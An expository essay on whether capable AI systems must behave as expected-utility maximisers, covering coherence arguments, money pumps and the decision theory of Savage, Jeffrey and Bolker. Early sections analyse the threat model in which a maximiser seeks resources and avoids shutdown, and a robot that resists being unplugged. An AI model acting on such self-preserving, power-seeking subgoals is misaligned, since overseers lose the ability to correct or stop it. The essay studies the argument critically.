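Several AI safety researchers have argued that very capable AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, because a system that didn't would be open to exploitation. They add that such maximisers are dangerous. How much we can learn from this prediction depends on how finely we divide outcomes. If any behaviour counts as maximising something, we may learn nothing from it.

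In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with goals will want to be rational, so it will turn its goals into a utility function and protect that function from modification. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent, meaning that their choices fit expected utility theory. If an AI much smarter than us had inconsistent preferences that we could notice and exploit, it could notice them too. It would then fix the inconsistency, unless the repair would use more resources than it saved. So we should expect to find no inconsistency that we could exploit.

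Such a maximiser is supposed to be dangerous because, whatever its goal, it can usually achieve more if it has more money and computing power and nobody switches it off. Researchers call gaining resources and avoiding shutdown convergent instrumental subgoals. A capable system that pursued them for a goal we don't share would compete with us for resources.

### A utility function for every machine

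Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a superintelligent system would look like an expected-utility maximiser, but denies that we can infer from this that it has a goal. The argument starts from a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's next action after every possible history of observations and actions. Take any policy you like and define a utility function by

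U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, the maximum, while an agent that does anything else gets 0 at some step. So the policy maximises U. We could have started with any policy, so every policy maximises some utility function. This is the same emptiness problem as before, but with whole histories instead of menus.

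The proof has a small gap, which a co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out in the comments. Imagine a machine on a table whose policy is to jerk to the left at once. It falls off and breaks, so its run ends after one step with a total of 1. If it had stayed still at first, it would have got 0 for that step but could then have followed its policy for nine more steps and finished with 9. The policy therefore doesn't maximise the total. We close the gap by making any departure from the policy forfeit all later utility. An agent that first departs at step k then ends with k − 1, whereas following the policy would have given it at least k. The original version also works if runs never end.

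One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. We can imagine its motors connected to a random number generator. It maximises a utility function of the kind just described, and nobody can exploit it, because it doesn't trade. But it is very different from a robot that wants to twitch as much as possible. Suppose the battery lasts for 100 twitches and there is a charger within reach. The two robots may behave identically until the battery is low. Then the robot that values the number of twitches would plug itself in, and might resist anyone who tried to unplug it, while the robot with random motors would run down.

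Shah argues that even an intelligent system could be like this. It might contain an accurate model of the world that has no effect on its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would want to build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems and doesn't follow from any theorem about consistent preferences.

### Three trades and an apple

In a comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky replied with a money pump like the one that cost Maurice €3. Suppose an agent strictly prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each improvement. It trades its apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for the apple, and ends up three cents poorer.

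That is how it looks if the outcome is only what the agent holds at the end. If the outcome is the whole history, the agent may have got exactly what it wanted. Suppose it values a cherry after the first trade, a banana after the second and an apple after the third at 2 units each, any other fruit at those times at 0, and each cent at 1.

| What the agent does | Value of fruit at the three times | Cents paid | Value of the history | Final holdings |
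|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to trade | 0 + 0 + 2 | 0 | 2 | Apple |
| Makes one trade | 2 + 0 + 0 | 1 | 1 | Cherry, 1 cent poorer |
| Makes two trades | 2 + 2 + 0 | 2 | 2 | Banana, 2 cents poorer |
| Makes all three trades | 2 + 2 + 2 | 3 | 3 | Apple, 3 cents poorer |

The last row is worse than the first if we judge by final holdings, at least for an agent that likes money, but it is the best of the four if we judge by histories. Grace (2021) gives an everyday example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Someone who buys a ticket to Paris and then a ticket home also ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them if they wanted a trip to Paris.

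We can try to find out which description fits by offering the agent another choice. Before the trades begin, we tell it what the trader will offer and say we will send him away for one cent. An agent that cares only about its final holdings should pay, since this saves it two cents. The agent in the table should refuse, because keeping the apple after paying would be worth 2 − 1 = 1, and the three trades are worth 3. But some other utility function over histories will fit an agent that pays, so the test helps only if we have already limited which functions we consider.

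### What an outcome has to leave out

People usually limit outcomes to states of the world at some late time, so how the agent got there doesn't matter. Another of Shah's examples, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", shows what this limit adds.

Put that agent in front of two levers, A and B. On Monday, lever A gets the living room tidy by six o'clock and lever B leaves it untidy. On Tuesday someone reverses the wiring, and the agent knows this. Pulling A costs a cent on both days, and pulling B is free. The agent pulls A both times. Let outcomes record only the state of the room at six and the money spent. If the agent is maximising utility, Monday's choice requires

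u(tidy, 1 cent) ≥ u(untidy, 0 cents),

and Tuesday's requires

u(untidy, 1 cent) ≥ u(tidy, 0 cents).

If the agent would also rather keep its money, then

u(tidy, 0) > u(tidy, 1) ≥ u(untidy, 0) > u(untidy, 1) ≥ u(tidy, 0).

The first and last terms are the same, so the utility of getting a tidy room for free would have to be greater than itself, and no utility function over these outcomes fits the agent's choices. A utility function over histories fits them easily, because it can assign higher utility to histories in which the agent pulls A.

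The proof depends on the assumption about money. Without it, the agent could be indifferent between all outcomes, and then every policy would maximise its utility. The proof also requires the state at six o'clock to leave out any trace of the past. If the agent keeps a log, the complete state of the world at six includes an entry for pulling lever A, and an agent could value that entry above everything else. So replacing histories with late states works only if the states are coarse, and someone has to choose what they include.

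The philosopher Adam Bales reaches a similar conclusion about a premise he calls informativeness, which says that we can make useful predictions about an AI from the fact that it acts as if it maximised expected utility. He rejects this premise because expected utility theory doesn't specify the utility function. (It doesn't specify the probabilities either, so a strange belief can explain an action as well as a strange desire can.) We could rescue the premise by limiting the utility functions an advanced AI might have, but we would first need to know something about such systems, and part of the argument's appeal was that it seemed to need so little of that knowledge. Bales wonders whether knowing an AI's goals would then tell us more than the formal theory does.

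In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) also finds Shah broadly correct but thinks the issue is more complex than Shah suggests.

### Would a capable AI fix every inconsistency?

Bales also doubts that advanced AI will act like an expected-utility maximiser. The argument that it will do so assumes what he calls exploitability, the claim that someone can use a money pump against any agent that violates an axiom of expected utility theory. He thinks this claim is unsupported for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires it to prefer a gamble between A and C to a sure B if the chance of C is small enough.

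An agent might prefer €10 to €5 but refuse to accept any risk of a particular catastrophe to get the €10. This agent violates continuity, because it prefers a sure €5 to every gamble between €10 and the catastrophe. It presumably also prefers €9.99 to €5, so by transitivity it prefers a sure €9.99 to any of those gambles. It will therefore give up a cent to remove any risk of the catastrophe, even one in a billion. The agent gets something it wants for its cent, though the trade may seem excessive. Bales imagines an AI designed to promote wellbeing that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Such an AI might well behave like this, and it isn't obvious that anyone could take advantage of it.

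We could drop continuity and use a formal theory that does without it, but such theories rule out less behaviour. Or we could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, an option Bales takes seriously as long as we remember that we have made the assumption.

His objections to avoidance, the premise that advanced AI won't be exploitable, seem more damaging. He agrees that people will work hard to make these systems competent and will stop using the less competent ones. But many successful organisations have inconsistent preferences. Suppose three directors of a company rank three plans as follows.

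| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director's ranking is transitive. But if they vote on two plans at a time, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. In principle, a clever trader could get this board to switch from X to Z, then to Y, then back to X. Companies still let boards decide by majority vote, presumably because such traders are rare or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk.

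An AI's inconsistent preferences about a rare mineral would likewise do no harm unless somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and has some of the mineral to trade. Perfect consistency wouldn't protect it from fraud, threats or people who know more about the stock market. Teaching it finance might be a better use of effort than making its preferences consistent. Calculating expected utilities over very detailed states of the world also takes more computation than any agent can manage, so a real system has to approximate.

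An AI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to give it the same inconsistent preferences. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it will spend resources to get A when it could have had C, which the original AI considers better.

Bales suggests a weaker conclusion, that the work that goes into AI systems will push them towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, particularly in situations they often face and where someone is likely to exploit them. It is hard to say how close the approximation will be.

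### Inconsistency on the inside

Grace accepts that every sequence of actions is compatible with maximising some utility function but objects to the conclusion people draw from this. A pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible.

Her argument depends on the difference between looking coherent and being coherent. Imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit and talk. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will give in. Both cars look the same from outside, but the second couple have a reason to change something, and they will probably settle the argument and drive off.

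An AI system could have a conflict like theirs. Grace describes an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will go only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, and still can't go to the morning classes. The assistant may have wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it has separate preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it has a reason to change by its own standards. If it doesn't change, its owner or its makers have a reason to change it, or a better assistant may replace it.

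Grace expects a system that resolves such conflicts to end up with preferences close to its original ones. If it is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, it might settle on a price of twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls, and even less likely to start wanting to twitch. It should also get better at pursuing what it already wanted, because it no longer undoes its own work.

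An agent can have consistent preferences, however, and still suit its owner badly. Suppose an AI values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. Its preferences are consistent because they distinguish between days. If its owner won't pay $13 for a red ball on any day, and the AI buys one for $15 on a Tuesday, together they have wasted money. Here the pressure to change the AI's preferences comes from the owner, whose outcomes are coarser than the AI's because they don't distinguish between days.

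It is unclear how much this pressure matters. Grace points out that humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the Allais choices. Coherence arguments also may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it. Her argument counters the claim that coherence can't affect behaviour, but it gives us little reason to expect a strong effect unless we know what a system is like internally.

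### Utility functions that are too complicated

Another way to give the argument content is to rule out very complicated utility functions. A policy with a separate random action for every history would need a table too large for any real machine to store. If a machine makes one yes-or-no observation at each step, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of observations after 300 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

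This excludes most policies but not the troublesome examples, "always twitch" and "always choose A", which are very short rules. Shah allows that an AI with an explicit utility function written into it would probably pursue goals, because anything we can write down has to be fairly simple. But that assumes something about how the AI works, which we can't infer from the consistency of its choices.

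Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, applies simplicity to our predictions instead. Suppose you want a computer program that predicts what the twitching robot will do. It could print "twitch" over and over, or it could model the whole world and work out which action best satisfies a utility function that favours twitching. The second program is much longer and no more accurate. To predict a chess program's moves, however, it can be more efficient to ask which move would help it win than to trace every line of its code. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected-utility maximiser.

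This explains well why the twitching robot doesn't seem to want anything. A program's length depends on the programming language, but Fernandez notes that changing the language alters the comparison by at most a fixed amount. That helps somewhat, though for a simple machine that amount could be larger than the difference we are trying to measure.

Replying to Fernandez, Shah objected to a related version of the idea, in which a system has a goal if assuming it has one is the best way a particular person can predict it. Many people without technical knowledge understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops are trying to do something, but they needn't fear that the laptops will take over the world. A mouse also has goals without being dangerous. In practice, finding out whether an expected-utility model predicts a new AI best may also require working out in detail what the AI will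 do. By then, we could probably check directly whether it would do anything dangerous.

### What training rewards

Yudkowsky's main reply to Shah is that developers train AI systems in environments where they are graded on later outcomes. A strategy that goes in circles, like the one with the fruit, wastes resources and gets a lower grade. Evolution does something similar to animals, which is why most of them behave in daily life as if they ranked the things they want. An agent could value going in circles for its own sake, but training would tend to remove it.

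Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is one form of training that fits this description well. A language model attempts a task, such as repairing software, and an automatic check grades the result, for example by running tests. Rewarding good results makes the model more likely to reuse the methods that produced them.

Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky's argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. Theorems about consistency can support the second part at most. To support the first, we need facts about training methods, competition between companies, or careless developers. Yudkowsky may be right about all of these, but disagreeing with him about them isn't a mistake in decision theory.

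The commenter illustrated the gap with a class of unruly teenagers who run a pretend stock market. They want the prices on the screen to show their favourite numbers, such as 666, and don't care about ending the lesson with a lot of pretend money. Nobody takes the obvious chances for profit that appear everywhere. Somebody else replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who traded sensibly. That answer works if some pupils do trade for profit and those who run out of money have to stop, but not if all of them prefer funny numbers and the teacher lets them go on playing.

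AI developers are more like a teacher who expels everyone with a low balance, so selection does occur. Grading results is also often easier than grading conduct. A bank knows every evening how much its trading program has made, while a court may take years to decide whether one of the trades was legal. A developer who uses whatever feedback is easiest to get will mostly reward outcomes. Developers can also grade conduct, or limit which outcomes a system compares, but doing so takes effort.

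Training selects an agent by what it does, and agents that want different things can earn the same grade. Suppose a robot gets full marks whenever the living room is tidy at six o'clock. One robot wants the room to be tidy at six. Another wants only to follow a routine of picking up each toy and putting it in the box. If the box is open, both get full marks. If somebody locks it, the first robot looks for another place to put the toys and the second gets stuck. Training in many different rooms would therefore favour the first, which seems to be the best reason to expect capable systems to care about outcomes. But a third robot might want the room to be tidy at six and at midnight. If keeping the room tidy until midnight took no extra work before six, this robot would do just as well as the first, and we couldn't tell from the grades which of the two we had trained.

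## Do preferences have to be about complete worlds?

A robot that wants the living room tidy at six has a preference about one room at one moment. So far we have described such preferences by sorting complete worlds into classes and giving each class a utility. But no person or machine can survey a complete world. Perhaps an agent can value smaller things, such as a car, a wet afternoon or a line in a contract, without first ranking the complete worlds that contain them.

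### Savage's small worlds

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives an example of a decision table about making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. One entry in the table is "no omelet, and five good eggs destroyed", but you would then have to choose between toast and a restaurant, and that choice would lead to others. Savage handles these later choices by treating acts as plans, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it turns out to be rotten.

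Taken to its limit, this means choosing one plan for the rest of your life, with an instruction for everything that might happen. Savage called this utterly ridiculous and added that nobody could plan even a picnic this way. People instead isolate a "small world", a simplified problem that leaves out most of life. Savage had no general rules for choosing one and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience.

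Savage's main example is Jones, who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. The value of a convertible to Jones depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, whether someone in his family falls ill, and whether prices rise. Buying one is therefore a gamble on everything that might happen to him while he owns it, even though he seems to be choosing between three certain results. In Savage's terms, a consequence in the small world is an act in the grand world, which is the fully detailed one. Each small-world state is a set of grand-world states, and together these sets partition the grand-world states.

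### Right choices, wrong probabilities

Suppose Jones thinks that a hot summer and a cool summer are equally likely. A convertible is worth 9 to him if the summer is hot and 3 if it is cool, so on average it is worth 6. Winning nothing is worth 0 either way. A bet that pays a convertible if the summer is hot and nothing if it is cool is worth 0.5 · 9 = 4.5 to him. A lottery ticket with a 75% chance of a convertible is worth the same, since 0.75 · 6 = 4.5. An economist who treats "a convertible" as a single outcome will conclude that Jones thinks a hot summer has a probability of 0.75.

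Savage gives a general formula for this distortion. If P is the agent's real probability, B is an event and h is a better prize than g, the probability we derive from the agent's bets is

Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where E(h − g) is the average advantage of h over g, and E(h − g | B) is its average advantage if B happens. For Jones and the hot summer, this is 0.5 · 9/6 = 0.75.

The economist will still predict Jones's bets correctly. A bet that wins Jones a convertible if the summer is cool is really worth 0.5 · 3 = 1.5 to him, and the economist's figure is 0.25 · 6 = 1.5. Savage proved that the error about what Jones believes cancels the error about what he wants whenever the small world satisfies all of Savage's axioms, a result he found somewhat surprising. He calls such a small world a pseudo-microcosm, and reserves "microcosm" for one that also gives the right probabilities.

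Other prizes may reveal the mistake. Suppose a television is worth 2 to Jones in any weather. A ticket that wins a television if the summer is hot is worth 1 to him, so he prefers a ticket with a 60% chance of a television, which is worth 1.2. But he prefers a ticket that wins a convertible if the summer is hot, worth 4.5, to one with a 60% chance of a convertible, worth 3.6. His bets for convertibles suggest that he thinks a hot summer is more than 60% likely, while his bets for televisions suggest that he thinks it is less likely than that. This violates Savage's axiom that which of two events you would rather bet on shouldn't depend on the prize. But bets for a surfboard worth 3 in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one would not reveal the mistake. They also give a probability of 0.75, because the surfboard's value varies with the weather in the same proportion as the convertible's.

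We can split the prize into "a convertible in a hot summer", worth 9, and "a convertible in a cool summer", worth 3. Jones's bets then fit a 0.5 probability of a hot summer. But they also fit a probability of 0.75 if both outcomes are worth 6, because choices depend only on the product of probability and utility. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) credits the economists Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann with setting out this problem in full. Savage's method gives unique probabilities only if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. Savage later told Aumann that he had written about small worlds partly because he was aware of such difficulties.

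Refinement can change the derived utilities too. Savage notes that a prize is, strictly speaking, an opportunity to choose among further acts. If Jones could sell the convertible in a cool summer for something worth 5, the car's average value would be 7 instead of 6. The probability derived from his bets would then be 0.5 · 9/7, or about 0.64.

The derived probabilities are correct when the small-world events make no difference, on average, to how much better one prize is than another. The two expectations in Savage's formula are then equal, so Q(B) = P(B). A lottery with numbered tickets in a drum is an example, since the number drawn doesn't affect what a car is worth to Jones. Adding the weather to the model would not change the probability of any number. Savage admitted that we can't check this condition without knowing a lot about the grand world. He thought the risk of being misled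 was remote, but still called the difficulty "ground for caution".

An agent's small worlds can also affect each other. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* argues that Savage's axioms justify maximising expected utility within a small world only if its lotteries are independent of those in the agent's other small worlds. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, a farmer earns €100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and her utility is the square root of her income. A bet that pays €100 in a dry year guarantees her €100, for a utility of 10, while a bet that pays €100 in a wet year gives her either €200 or nothing, for an expected utility of about 7.1. If the model leaves out the farm, both bets are a 50% chance of €100, so her strong preference for the first looks irrational. Without independence, the axioms lead to a more general rule,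 which includes as a special case a theory of disappointment like those economists use to explain the Allais choices.

*Savage Revisited* (Shafer 1986) concludes that people construct small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis compares a real decision to a gambler's decision in a game of chance. The comparison is convincing for tickets in a drum, but less so for convertibles and the weather. Binmore (2017) complains that modern followers of Savage apply his theory everywhere, although Savage called it "preposterous" to do so outside a small world. The complaint about current practice seems fair, but Savage used that word for planning carried to extremes. He kept the single choice of a whole life as the ideal behind his axioms, so his small worlds simplify complete worlds without replacing them.

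### Jeffrey's propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory has no separate states, acts and outcomes. "The summer is hot", "Jones buys a convertible" and "Jones is happy" are all propositions, and each has a probability P and a desirability V. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Jones will own a convertible next summer, and that this could happen in three ways.

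| Jones owns a convertible and the summer is | Probability | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Cool and dry | 0.04 | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| Cool and wet | 0.06 | 2 | 0.12 |

Owning a convertible in a cool summer has a desirability of (0.18 + 0.12)/0.10 = 3. If we divide the possibilities only into hot and cool, owning a convertible has a desirability of (0.10 · 9 + 0.10 · 3)/0.20 = 6. Using all three rows gives 1.20/0.20, which is also 6. The answer would still be 6 if we also divided cool, wet summers by the colour of Jones's hat, because the product of probability and desirability adds up across the parts of a proposition, just as probability does.

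Jeffrey's theory also handles the bet that misled the economist, without needing a prize that is worth the same in all weathers. The desirability of "Jones takes the bet and the summer is hot" is 9, and that of "Jones takes the bet and the summer is cool" is 0. If each kind of summer has a probability of 0.5, taking the bet has a desirability of 4.5.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows when this agrees with the usual rule. Let S₁ to Sₙ be a partition of the possibilities into states. Jeffrey's formula then gives the desirability of an act A as the sum of the terms

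V(A and Sᵢ) · P(Sᵢ | A).

If the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about, V(A and Sᵢ) is the utility of the outcome in that cell of the table. If the act also doesn't affect the probability of the state, P(Sᵢ | A) equals P(Sᵢ), and the sum is the act's expected utility. The economist's table for Jones fails because "a convertible" doesn't settle everything Jones cares about.

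### A state that appears twice

Invariance under splitting is harder to get without probabilities. Laplace's rule, a traditional one for people who have no probabilities, gives every state the same weight. Suppose an option is worth 10 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. It averages 5 and beats a sure 4. If we divide the bad state in two, according to whether a coin in another room shows heads or tails, the option averages about 3.33 and loses to the sure 4. An agent who gave each of the original states a probability of 1/2 would divide the bad state's half into two quarters, and the option's value would stay at 5.

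Binmore thinks this sensitivity is reason enough to reject Laplace's rule. Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that every plausible rival has the same problem. His proof uses three options, with the second state already divided in two.

| Option | State 1 | State 2, heads | State 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
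| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the division, X was worth 2 or 1 and Y was worth 1 or 2. Neither state is more probable than the other, so a symmetrical rule ranks X and Y equally. If splitting a state makes no difference, they remain equal in the table. Y and Z are also equal by symmetry, because exchanging the first and last columns turns one into the other. By transitivity, X and Z must then be equal. But Z is at least as good as X in every state and better in one, so Z should win. (The proof also assumes that adding or removing a third option doesn't change how two others compare.)

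The argument fails at the comparison of Y and Z once we account for probabilities. If State 1 has a probability of 1/2 and the other states have 1/4 each, exchanging the first and last columns matters, because X and Y are then worth 1.5 and Z is worth 1.75.

Someone who doesn't assign probabilities to states needs a principled way to decide which states to list. Gustafsson considers counting two states as distinct when some possible option would have different outcomes in them. But this is probably true of almost any two states, including those that differ only in the coin, so the number of states would be enormous.

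### What the ranking leaves open

In 1966 the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that an agent's ranking of propositions can be represented by a P and a V that obey Jeffrey's formula if the ranking satisfies certain axioms. One of these, Averaging, requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when they are incompatible and one is better. Mongin and Baccelli accept that Averaging is relatively undemanding, but they see no reason to accept another axiom, Impartiality, except that the proof needs it. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is incompatible with both and better or worse than them. If "A or C" and "B or C" are also equally good, this indicates that A and B are equally probable. Impartiality requires that if this holds for one such C, it holds for all of them.

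They also object that the ranking may not determine the agent's probabilities. For example, suppose an agent thinks hot and cool summers are equally likely, with desirabilities of 1 and −1, so that "the summer is hot or cool" has a desirability of 0. For every proposition A, we can replace the original numbers with

P′(A) = P(A) · [1 + V(A)/2] and V′(A) = V(A) / [1 + V(A)/2].

| Summer | P | V | P · V | P′ | V′ | P′ · V′ |
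|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Cool | 0.50 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

The products are unchanged and the new probabilities still add up, so Jeffrey's formula holds for both sets of numbers. Both sets also rank all propositions in the same order, as long as every desirability is above −2. Again, we can't tell whether the agent gives a hot summer a probability of 0.5 or 0.75.

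Bolker showed that the probabilities are unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit. In the example, our replacement would give a negative probability to a proposition with a desirability of −3. Mongin and Baccelli consider the assumption of unlimited desirability artificial. James Joyce's solution is to add a second ranking, of how likely the agent considers each proposition. Mongin and Baccelli object that this abandons the tradition of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. For most purposes this seems a minor drawback, since we can ask Jones what weather he expects.

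Mongin and Baccelli's remaining complaint is that Jeffrey blurs useful distinctions. Jones can decide to buy a convertible but can't decide that the summer will be hot, yet Jeffrey's theory treats both as the same kind of proposition. The philosopher Richard Bradley restores the distinctions by representing an act as a set of conditional statements, such as "if the summer is hot, Jones gets a convertible". He then argues that expected utility theory demands more than rationality requires. Mongin and Baccelli agree with his conclusion but would argue for it from the theories economists developed in response to Allais and Ellsberg.

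### What an outcome may include

In Jeffrey's theory any proposition can have a desirability, so the theory can assign one to "nothing, having turned down a certain million". Bradley and Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, extend the theory to propositions about what would have happened otherwise, so that someone with the Allais preferences can still be maximising desirability. The extended theory gives the standard expected-utility formula only under further conditions, and they argue that these conditions have highly implausible consequences for what a rational agent should believe.

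Many economists would not allow such outcomes. In *Localism in decision theory*, Schwarz uses "localism" for the view that outcomes can include only a restricted list of features, such as money, status or wellbeing. On this view, they can't include the act that produced them, the state or the rejected alternatives. Suppose one person sells a concert ticket for $50 and another decides not to buy one for $50. Both may end up with the same amount of money and no ticket, so a localist has to count these as the same outcome, even though people often mind giving up a ticket more than not getting one.

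Buchak defends localism as a way to avoid the emptiness problem. Schwarz replies that even without localism, the Bolker-Jeffrey axioms restrict preferences between propositions.

Schwarz thinks that if we do want to exclude unreasonable desires, localism draws the line in a strange place. It permits a basic desire to own either 48,526 concert tickets or a number of dollars divisible by 217, but not a basic desire for fairness.

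### Without any complete worlds

In Jeffrey's theory, a complete world would be a proposition so specific that nothing could be added to it. Mathematicians call such a proposition an atom. Bolker's theorem assumes that there are no atoms, so every proposition that could be true divides into more specific ones that could also be true.

Suppose a dart lands somewhere on a line from 0 to 1. "It lands between 0.3 and 0.4" is a proposition, and we can divide it into "between 0.3 and 0.35" and "between 0.35 and 0.4", then divide those, and so on. Mongin and Baccelli note that Bolker's structure is essentially the same as this line, if we treat sets of points as equal when they differ by a set of length zero. A single point has length zero, so "it lands at exactly 0.35" counts as the same proposition as a contradiction.

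Suppose the desirability of each interval is ten times its midpoint. "Between 0.3 and 0.4" has desirability 3.5, and its halves have desirabilities 3.25 and 3.75, which average 3.5. The agent can rank all the intervals without ranking any points. We could assign each point x a utility of 10x, and the average over each interval would equal its desirability. But we could also change the utility at 0.35 to a million without affecting any average, so the preferences don't depend on the utility we assign to any particular point.

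The drawback of this freedom is that every proposition except a contradiction must have a positive probability, since Jeffrey's formula would otherwise require us to divide by zero. Mongin and Baccelli point out that game theorists often need to consider events with zero probability, such as a move that a player is certain her opponent won't make.

The AI safety researcher Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Bolker and Jeffrey's framework to criticise a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a rational agent has a utility for each world, and a computer program could calculate that utility to any accuracy. If the agent cares about beauty, the program has to identify what is beautiful from a description of quarks. Demski would instead start with whatever the agent can think about, so tables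 and chairs would have the same standing as quarks.

His other objection is that reductive utility excludes some simple preferences. Suppose your utility is 10 if you ever press a certain button and −10 if you never do. We can write a world as a string of digits, one for each day, with a 1 if you press the button that day and a 0 if you don't. A program that searches for a 1 will run for ever if every digit is 0. It can't stop after a million zeros, because the next digit might be a 1, which would change the correct answer from −10 to 10.

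An agent that works with expectations doesn't need to read the whole string. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.1 to never pressing the button, 0.45 to pressing it on the first day, 0.225 to the second day, and half as much to each day after that. It can update these probabilities every evening.

| Days without pressing | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 8.0 |
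| 3 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.22 | −5.6 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −9.8 |

Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent presses it at once.

A reviewer of Demski's post agrees that tying preferences to microscopic physics is a mistake, but thinks the post's framework only hints at a solution. Someone still has to specify the propositions' language and how observations change their desirability, and then prove something useful about agents built this way. The reviewer adds that another approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, deals with the problem while keeping utility functions.

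The reviewer also doubts that expectations are so easy to calculate. Suppose we pick a computer program at random and press the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of days by running programs for that many steps. But no method can calculate, to any desired accuracy, the probability that we ever press the button, because that would require knowing which programs eventually halt. The agent's expected utility is then uncomputable, just as the utility function was.

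Demski's preferred version relies on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under limited computing power, which requires only that the agent's expectations are not too easy to exploit through bets. Such an agent may still go wrong if waiting has a benefit. Suppose pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n. Each day is then worth more than the one before, so there is no best day. The agent could wait for ever, always expecting to press the button later, and end up with −10. Demski concedes that its beliefs would be coherent, and that we might have strong objections if a system we built did this.

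In the discussion of the post, one critic calls utility functions of this kind strange and poorly motivated, while Demski doesn't want to rule out preferences that humans might have. The critic suggests defining utility on larger things, such as people, and using physics only to predict what will happen to them. This seems a good answer to the complaint about quarks, because the owner of the vase can have a utility function on coarse outcomes without knowing any physics. Demski's argument therefore counts against making utility depend on the finest details, not against utility functions in general.

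### Choosing between descriptions

People often choose between descriptions instead of fully specified things. A parliament votes on the text of a law, and a manager decides how to word a memo. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (Piermont and Pivato, 2024) starts with a ranking of such descriptions and assumes nothing about states, outcomes or probabilities. It requires only that we can join descriptions with "and" and "or". A description needn't have an opposite, since it may make sense to talk about all apples but not about all non-apples.

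Two axioms describe a cautious agent. The first is that making a description more specific never makes it worse, because this can remove bad possibilities but can't add any. The second is that if two descriptions are each strictly better than a third, the description "one or the other" is too. Piermont and Pivato prove that any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies these axioms compares descriptions by their worst cases.

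Suppose a crisp apple is worth 5, a bruised apple 1, a ripe banana 3 and a spotted banana 2. The cautious agent prefers "a banana" to "an apple", since the worst banana is worth 2 and the worst apple 1. It prefers "a crisp apple" to both. If all four fruits were equally probable, Jeffrey's formula would rank "an apple" above "a banana", at 3 to 2.5. It would also rank "an apple" above "a bruised apple", whereas the cautious agent considers them equally good.

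This theory derives fully specified outcomes in its proof instead of assuming them. Each outcome corresponds to the collection of all the descriptions that are true of it, and the ranking of descriptions determines a ranking of outcomes. A single description may never be enough to pick out one outcome, because we can always add more detail, such as an apple's weight, its variety or whether anyone has dropped it.

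The worst case doesn't change if we list it twice, so this rule passes the test that Laplace's rule fails. But it ranks Gustafsson's options X and Z equally, because both have a worst result of 1, even though Z is better in one state and worse in none. It also ignores how likely the worst case is. "An apple" includes poisoned apples and "a banana" includes poisoned bananas, so if poison is the worst possibility for both, an agent following this rule is indifferent between them.

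This kind of caution makes more sense when an opponent will choose which outcome fitting the description occurs, such as a business partner looking for ways to exploit a contract. If the agent itself can choose the fruit, Piermont and Pivato's reversed axioms lead it to compare the best cases, so it should ask for an apple.

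## When do two agents want the same thing?

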